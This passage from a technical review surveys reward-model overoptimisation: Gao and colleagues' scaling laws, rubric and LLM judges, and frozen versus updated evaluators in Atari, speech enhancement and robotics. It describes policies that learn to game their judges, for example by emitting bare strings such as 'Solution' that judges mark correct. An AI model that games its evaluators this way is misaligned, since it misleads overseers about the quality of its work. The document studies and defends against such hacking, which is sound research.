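The next table shows how adding ArtifactReward to training changed results on a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. The arrows run from the result without it to the result with it. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70 per cent, realism at 20 and beauty at 10.

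| Reward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| GDino | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.516 → 0.523 |

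ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, by 0.06 to 0.19. The overall gains were smaller, and beauty scores fell whenever HPS was among the rewards, probably because the colours became less vivid. On a second benchmark, which used other automatic judges, the 1B model's total scores rose by only 1 to 3 per cent.

The results without ArtifactReward show that the same fixed reward can help a weak generator and harm a stronger one. Every reward improved realism for the 1B model, which has about a billion parameters, despite the faults described above. This model started out so weak that even a flawed reward could improve it. The 7B model started from a higher level, and training it on HPS or GDino alone made its images less realistic. Training on HPS also lowered its overall score.

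All these benchmark scores came from automatic judges, which may miss some of the same faults as the rewards. ArtifactReward is also a fixed evaluator, and it scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Longer training against it could favour those flaws.

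## How much optimisation a fixed reward model can take

The image experiments show that training against a fixed evaluator can go too far, but they don't show how to predict when. In 2022, Gao and colleagues looked for a way to predict this using language models. They measured how the target changes as a policy moves away from its starting point, and how the turning point depends on the reward model's size and training data. Their models are now old, but researchers still compare newer results with theirs.

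### A large reward model in place of people

The gold reward model, which stood in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used its scores to label 100,000 comparisons, marking the higher-scoring response in each as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

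The policies were GPT-3 models, most with 1.2 billion parameters, first trained on human-written demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised them against the small reward models using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The small reward models stayed frozen, and the gold model scored the results without influencing training.

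For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a reward model with 12 million parameters selected as the number of draws increased.

| Draws | Selected answer | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
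| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten draws were enough to find the right answer, but selecting from more draws replaced it with wrong answers that scored higher on the reward model. Gold scores for a single question jump like this, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Write $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for the policy's distance from its starting point, and $R(d)$ for the gain in average gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the two methods:

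$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

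For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so

$$d^*=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\Big), \qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

The formulas also give the point at which optimisation has undone all its gains. For best-of-n, this is at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats, reaching it takes about 150 draws, while losing all the gains takes 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. For reinforcement learning, the gains disappear at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. A training run can reach this point much more easily than best-of-n can, because its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

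Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (5.9 nats). They then extended the experiment to 60,000 draws (10.0 nats), and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. The formula extrapolated well from the early part of each run to the later part, but they had already seen the later results when they chose it. It also can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. A version with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

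Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n, both before reaching its peak gold score and while declining from it. Developers who train a policy therefore can't take a safe divergence limit from best-of-n experiments, even with the same reward model. The two methods look more alike when their gold scores are plotted against the small reward model's score, and in that comparison reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

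### Why noise alone cannot make the gold score fall

If a reward model's score is the target plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected target keeps rising with the score. Because the noise $Z$ is independent of the target $X$, the covariance of $X$ with the score $X+Z$ is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and the variance of the score is $\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. For normal variables, the expected target is a linear function of the score, and its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score. This slope is the fraction in the formula near the start, and it is positive however large the noise is. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds if the noise is not normal but stays within a narrow range. Their gold scores did fall, so the reward models' errors can't all have been of these kinds. Heavy-tailed errors could produce a fall, but Gao and colleagues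 think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy's responses become less like the reward model's training data. They link this effect to $\beta$.

They associate noise with the slower rise of the gold score early in optimisation, when both scores increase roughly in proportion to $d$. If the small model's score rose by 1.5 for each unit of distance and the gold score by 1, a third of the apparent improvement would come from selecting for noise. Nobody measured the noise separately, though, and causal Goodhart would also slow the gold score's rise.

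### The size of the reward model, its data and the policy

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. The peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small reduction in $\beta$ moves it a long way. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raises the maximum gain by about a third.

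More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers could not find a simple formula for the effect of data. They suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of size, but found only weak evidence for this.

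The policy's size mattered less than they had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. One might have expected the stronger policy to find the reward model's errors sooner.

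That result rests on only two policies, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. The paper also cites a later experiment in which a policy with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. Those policies learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Such methods still get worse at high divergence, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

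### The KL penalty as early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty, which keeps a policy near its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run earlier. Policies with stronger penalties settled at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The small reward model's score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider.

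This fits the earlier algebra, in which a penalty recovers the data exactly only if the score is an accurate log ratio. Developers still have to choose the penalty's strength, which is as hard as deciding when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

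### What a simulated target leaves out

The gold model's scores can differ from human judgment. In the riddle above, it rated the pothole higher than the sponge, so a policy that learned to answer "a pothole" would count as an improvement. The experiment measures only the gap between a small reward model and a large one. Ordinary training has a second gap, between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

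The simulation may also make the small models' task unusually easy or hard. The gold model's judgements are always consistent, unlike people's, and the errors of similar networks may be correlated. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, question answering with a web browser, but did not report a full set of measurements. They also assumed that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might break down for policies that could. Both formulas describe a single fixed reward model, and retraining it between rounds would raise the predicted score.

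### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues have since proposed the formula for data that the 2022 study lacked. They derive it from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, they prove that

$$\text{expected gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

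Here $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average, which explains both parts of the minimum. A budget of $K$ nats allows about as much selection as $e^K$ draws, so the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is proportional to $d$, like the early part of the best-of-n curve. $M$ comparisons can include at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the data can't support a better choice than the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(2pM)$, moving the policy further can't raise the bound and risks overoptimisation.

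They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed policy and found the number of samples at which the gold score peaked.

The peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40 per cent between 600 comparisons and 300,000. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for plain $\log M$ and 57 per cent for a straight line in $M$. The same pattern appeared when a third of the labels were wrong, and when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

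In the theory, the comparisons give no information about responses that do not appear in them. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new responses, so the good fit is better evidence for the formula than the proof is. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. A trained policy can produce responses that its starting version would almost never produce, and a reward model is most likely to fail on those.

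### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. It reads two responses and writes a verdict on which is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time. They then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

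The researchers trained half of the small judges to give a verdict immediately and used reinforcement learning to train the other half to reason first. They then froze each judge and used it to train policies. The policy repeatedly wrote pairs of new stories, the judge picked one from each pair, and training made the preferred story more likely. At intervals, the gold judge compared the policies' stories and gave each policy an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players.

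At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak rating. The average difference was 126 points, and in five of the eight, the difference was clearly larger than the sampling uncertainty. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peaks, 130 points on average compared with 60.

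The same reversal appeared between two checkpoints of one reasoning judge. The judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 per cent of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3 per cent after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained a better policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will hold up in training, which is evidence against predicting robustness from held-out error alone.

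Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The gold judge also answered without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the small non-reasoning judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, much larger judge to compare some of the best outputs, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The stories also lost variety despite high gold ratings. In one run with a non-reasoning judge, 94 per cent of them opened with the same line.

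Larger judges usually produced better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. The policy's size mattered more than in the 2022 study. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion one around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's errors sooner, but these peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so they do not directly contradict the earlier result.

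Weakening the regularisation, which limits how far the policy moves from a reference policy, improved the gold rating within the range tested. This is consistent with the rating rising to a peak and then falling as the policy moves further away, because a looser limit helps any policy that has not yet reached the peak.

### Judges that reward an empty answer

A policy can learn to fool a judge even when the judge has the correct answer to compare with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. During training, the policy stopped solving problems and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking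 as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table compares how often each judge accepted these strings with how well it agreed with people on ordinary responses. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average (%) | Worst case (%) |
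|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet accepted two thirds of the empty answers. An ordinary test set contains few responses consisting only of the word "Solution", so agreement there reveals little about this flaw. But a policy in training can produce that response thousands of times once it earns a reward.

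Making the judge larger did not reliably help. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good agreement and fairly few false acceptances, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted empty answers more often. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts sometimes made the results worse, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's false-acceptance rate from 13 to 88 per cent on one set of school arithmetic problems. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced a larger model's rate on the same problems from 88 per cent to zero, but many questions outside mathematics can't be judged that way.

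Zhao and colleagues trained the judge Master-RM-7B partly on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. It rejected nearly all ten strings, none of which were in its training data. But the strings were a fixed list, and a policy trained against the new judge could search for other errors, as image evolution did when Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifiers on fooling images. These judges also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

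### Rubrics

For open-ended questions without a reference answer, developers may give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models.

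Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10 per cent of medical criteria. During training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The whole panel rejected 39 per cent of these early in training and 65 per cent by the end, so the policy's apparent progress came increasingly from the judge's errors. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge showed about the same rise as the smaller policy.

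The weak judge made simple mistakes. It often accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, only implied something they needed to state, or covered the right general topic but not the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

A better judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After medical training with the strong judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 86 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original policy on 78 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded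 the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall as in 2022. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the gold judge. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

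A gap between two judges' scores is not enough to show exploitation, because one judge may be stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the two score curves moving in opposite directions, which a constant difference in strictness can't produce. The gold judge's errors could still change as the policy does. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty by planting known biases in a judge, so they can tell which flaw a policy exploits and when it starts.

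Checking a policy against a panel of strong models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were without the rubric. The probability rose as the policy learned the rubric. Under the weak judge, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, then levelled off or fell. The weak judge's own score was no use as a warning, because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

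### Replacing learned rewards with rules

Some developers avoid learned rewards where they can. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rules that check whether a final answer is correct and in the right format. For programming problems, a compiler helped evaluate the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave a similar reason for using rules wherever possible.

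DeepSeek still used learned rewards for some purposes. V3 used a reward model for tasks such as creative writing, where no rule can identify a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover R1, notes that R1's final stage added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. Earlier stages had already trained the model's reasoning with rule-based rewards.

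Rules can also be less accurate than the judges they replace. Zhao and colleagues report that a rule-based checker called math-verify was right 67 per cent of the time on a benchmark for checking answers against a reference, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-4o. A developer may still prefer the checker if its mistakes are harder for a policy to exploit.

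## Experiments that compare a frozen evaluator with an updated one

Most of the experiments so far train a model against a frozen evaluator. To measure how much of the damage comes from freezing, researchers also have to train for the same task with an evaluator that keeps learning. Four lines of work did this between 2017 and 2019, two with Atari video games, one with speech recordings and one with robots. They established the contrast between frozen and updated evaluators, though their networks were small by current standards.

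### Atari policies with early feedback only

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train policies for tasks where nobody can write down a scoring rule. Their system shows a person two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asks which is better. A reward model learns to predict the person's answers, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. These steps run at the same time, so the reward model keeps receiving comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour.

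The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' total rewards into a predicted preference.

To test whether the timing of feedback matters, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that gathered every comparison at the start of training. For this test, a program replaced the human judges and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The version that gathered all its feedback at the start used 5,000 comparisons, and the one that spread feedback over training used 5,500. The researchers trained three policies per game with each version.

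The policies with only early feedback did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre results.

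In Pong, an untrained policy loses nearly every point, so the early clips include many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model trained on these clips can learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. An endless volley then earns close to the highest predicted reward available. With later comparisons, the reward model would also have learned from clips in which a more skilful policy won points.

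This experiment can't separate the effect of freezing from the effect of poor data. Clips of a beginner are a bad basis for judging an expert, and a developer might solve that problem by collecting clips of good play before training, without updating the evaluator afterwards.

### Reward models from successful runs

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They trained policies on nine games, starting each policy with recordings of an expert human player. Training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round, the reward model received new comparisons and trained on everything collected so far. It received 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 later, about half of them in the first quarter of training. A program again supplied the labels in most runs.

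For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new policy from scratch for the same 50 million steps. This frozen evaluator had learned from all 6,800 comparisons, including many of skilled play. One might have expected the new policies to do better than the originals, which had spent much of their training with a half-trained reward model.

The policies trained against the frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Policies trained with the updated reward model had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. In the published curves for the new policies, which show one run per game, the predicted reward rises while the game score collapses.

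An ordinary accuracy check would not have predicted this. When Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted and true rewards on play by the successful policies, the two generally agreed well, especially when added up over 1,000 steps. The agreement was looser over 25 steps, the length of a clip, and they think policies exploited this in games where the exact timing of a reward matters. This may have been possible because the predicted preference depends only on each clip's total, so the comparisons give little information about which moment earned the points. If the reward model gives some of the credit for picking up an object to the moments just before, for example, a policy might earn more by hovering beside the object than by picking it up.

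Ibarz and colleagues also saw exploitation with updated reward models, but it persisted only when the feedback was frozen. In some runs with updated models, particularly those with noisy labels, the game score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose. Once the new behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips and was labelled as bad, and the updated reward model then scored it lower.

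Even the updated reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time. With human annotators, new labels arrived only about every 12 rounds, or 1.2 million steps. The experiment therefore compares short freezes with one very long freeze. This fits Metz and colleagues' finding that GAN training became less stable the longer each past discriminator stayed in use.

A reward model that trained one policy successfully could still fail with another, probably because its later comparisons came from the first policy's play and so corrected the errors that policy had found. A second policy, learning from scratch, can find different errors. If this explanation is right, the evaluator needs data on the mistakes of the particular policy it is training, as well as plenty of data on skilled play. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers froze only one reward model per game.

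Updating the evaluator also can't fix labels that reward the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, human annotators favoured clips in which the policy hit the ball, whether or not it scored. Dropping the ball was then sometimes worthwhile for the policy because the restart gave it an easy hit, even though annotators kept giving feedback throughout training.

### A network that imitates a speech-quality score

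Speech enhancement removes background noise from a recording. Researchers often grade the result with PESQ, a standard formula that compares the processed recording with a clean original and predicts how listeners would rate it, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. PESQ is too complicated to provide gradients, so a model can't easily train on it directly.

Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained a network called Quality-Net to predict PESQ, using noisy recordings and recordings that a separate enhancement model had processed. They then froze Quality-Net and used it to fine-tune an enhancement model already trained in the usual way, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the clean speech.

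A short period of fine-tuning raised the average PESQ from 2.467 to 2.569 on TIMIT, a collection of read sentences with added noise, and from 2.529 to 2.713 on a second collection, Voice Bank. A separate measure of intelligibility hardly changed. In a blind test, 15 listeners clearly preferred the fine-tuned model's output to the original model's, so the early gain in PESQ reflected better-sounding speech.

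Fu and colleagues report that Quality-Net's gradients pointed in the right direction only for the first few iterations. After many more iterations, the true PESQ score fell while the predicted score kept rising. They attribute this to Quality-Net never having been trained on speech from the altered model. They had limited how much a small change in the recording could change Quality-Net's output, but this did not prevent the failure.

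The same group's next system, which Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019) describe in *MetricGAN*, updates the network during training. In each iteration, the enhancement model $G$ processes some noisy recordings $x$, and a program computes the true PESQ of the results. The scoring network $D$ then trains to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(D(y,y)-1)^2 + (D(G(x),y)-Q(G(x),y))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ is the clean recording and $Q$ is the true PESQ, rescaled so that the best possible score is 1. The first term trains $D$ to give clean speech a score of 1, and the second trains it to match the PESQ score of $G$'s current output. An ordinary discriminator would instead be trained to score everything from $G$ as 0, however good it was. $G$ is then trained to bring $D$'s score as close to 1 as possible.

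The two papers report scores at four of the same noise levels on TIMIT. The unprocessed recordings have identical scores in both, which suggests that the researchers used the same test recordings. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means less noise. "Ordinary" refers to each paper's conventionally trained baseline model.

| Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Unprocessed | Ordinary, first paper | Frozen Quality-Net, brief fine-tuning | Ordinary, second paper | MetricGAN |
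|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.375 | 2.908 | 3.010 | 2.913 | 2.967 |
| 6 | 1.963 | 2.504 | 2.614 | 2.520 | 2.616 |
| 0 | 1.589 | 2.065 | 2.171 | 2.086 | 2.200 |
| −6 | 1.242 | 1.569 | 1.671 | 1.583 | 1.711 |
| Average | 1.792 | 2.262 | 2.367 | 2.276 | 2.374 |

The final scores are nearly the same, and each method gains about 0.1 over its own baseline. On this test, updating the network did not produce noticeably better speech than freezing it and stopping early. Updating had its advantage during training, where MetricGAN started from random weights, used no other loss, and improved its PESQ on validation recordings faster than the conventionally trained models did. The frozen Quality-Net method needed a model that already worked, and someone had to stop the fine-tuning in time. Knowing when to stop takes true PESQ scores, so the frozen method still needs some fresh labels.

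On Voice Bank, MetricGAN scored 2.86 and Quality-Net scored 2.713, but the difference is hard to interpret. A conventionally trained baseline of the same general design scored 2.71 in *MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) and 2.529 in the Quality-Net paper, a larger gap than the one between the two methods.

A year after MetricGAN, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2020) used a setup closer to the original fine-tuning in *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing*. They fine-tuned a trained enhancement model against a network of Quality-Net's design, but updated the network during fine-tuning. PESQ rose from 2.966 to 3.104. This gain is not directly comparable with the earlier ones either, because the model and the recordings were new.

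The results also depend on how the scoring network is updated. MetricGAN keeps the enhancement model's earlier outputs, with their true scores, and trains the scoring network on some of them again. Fu and colleagues varied how many of these old outputs the network reused on Voice Bank and got the following results. The last column is a separate prediction of how listeners would rate the remaining background noise, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

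| Share of stored outputs reused | PESQ | Predicted background-noise rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | 3.38 |
| 10 per cent | 3.02 | 3.23 |
| 20 per cent | 3.05 | 3.15 |

They think that if the network stops training on old outputs, it gets worse at scoring them, as GAN discriminators do, and its gradients become less accurate. With this and other changes, PESQ reached 3.15.

The background-noise rating fell as PESQ rose. PESQ is itself a fixed evaluator, so updating the network keeps it close to PESQ but not necessarily to what listeners want. PESQ ignores differences at high frequencies, and the 2020 paper reports that training for it could add audible high-frequency noise. The paper recommends using the method mainly with models that can only filter the original recording, because they are less able to add new sounds.

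### Robots and success classifiers

A robot's task is often easier to specify with pictures of the finished job than with a formula. A developer can train a classifier to distinguish these examples of success from other situations, and use the logarithm of its predicted probability of success as the reward. The examples of failure usually come from a policy that moves at random. Training the robot on this reward can then lead it into situations that resemble neither set of examples but that the classifier mistakes for success.

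*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Justin Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, a method that updates the classifier throughout training. After each round, VICE labels the situations the policy has just reached as failures and retrains the classifier. No person checks these labels, so some real successes are mislabelled as failures.

This works for the same reason a GAN does. A real success resembles both the developer's examples and the new failed ones, so the classifier can't confidently reject it. A situation that merely fools the classifier appears only among the failed examples, so its score falls. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly compares the policy to a GAN's generator and the classifier to its discriminator. SERL is a software package for training real robots, and it offers both VICE and a fixed classifier.

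The 2018 paper tests VICE on three simulated tasks. A point has to move through a small maze, a four-legged robot called an ant has to crawl to a spot three metres away, and a robot arm has to push an object to a target. The developers supplied 1,000 examples of success for the maze, 500 for the ant and 10,000 for the arm. They also trained policies on a true success signal, which gives a reward of 1 inside the goal area and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs. "Throughout" means the objective was to be at the goal at every step, and "once" means it was to reach the goal at least once.

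| Task | Objective | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Throughout | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | Once | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | Throughout | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | Once | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing | Throughout | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing | Once | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE came closer to the goal than the fixed classifier in every row. The difference in the maze is small compared with the variation between runs, but the other two differences are clear. With the fixed classifier and the "once" objective, the ant finished farther from the goal, on average, than it had started.

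These distances do not prove that the policies exploited the fixed classifier. A policy can also fail because its reward gives it too little guidance. That seems to be why policies trained on the true success signal, which can't be wrong about success, did worse than VICE with the ant and the arm. The signal stays at 0 until the robot happens to reach the goal, whereas VICE's reward can increase as the robot gets nearer. Too little guidance could also explain some of VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier. Plotting the fixed classifier's score alongside the distance, as Ibarz and colleagues did with predicted reward and game score, would help to distinguish this from exploitation.

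VICE also differs from the fixed classifier in more than its updates. Its classifier has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p$ is the part that the network learns. The formula takes account of how likely the current policy was to act as it did, which an ordinary success classifier does not.

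### Asking a person about the highest-scoring situations

VICE can need thousands of examples of success, and its original version needed millions of steps of practice, which is too many for a physical robot. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted it to learn from much less practice and had a human user label some situations. At regular intervals, the system shows the user the situation that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last label, and the user says whether it is a success.

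Active-learning systems often request labels for the examples that a classifier is least sure of, but Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well. A policy is trained to get high scores, so the errors that matter most are failures that the classifier confidently rates as successes. Requesting a label for the highest-scoring situation is a direct way to find them.

The experiment compared four methods on a real robot arm, which had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. Each task came with 80 pictures of the completed task. Training took between one and a half and four hours, and the user answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book. The table gives the success rate over ten trials.

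| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed completely on all three tasks. For the mug, 25 answers over about 6,200 steps raised the success rate from 0 to 60 per cent, which suggests that a few labels can help a lot if they address the evaluator's worst errors. But neither kind of update was reliable alone. The questions alone did not help with the book, and VICE's automatic labels did not help with the mug, perhaps because 80 pictures were too few for a method that tends to overfit when examples of success are few.

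Ten trials of a finished policy do not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The simulated tasks give a better idea, because the researchers trained each method five times. VICE with questions opened a cabinet door almost every time, while the fixed classifier failed in nearly every run.

### Extra labels or more relevant ones

In all four lines of work, the frozen evaluator failed on behaviour or recordings that were missing from its training data, while the updated evaluator learned from the model's current output. But an updated evaluator often also receives more labels, and more data might have improved a frozen evaluator too.
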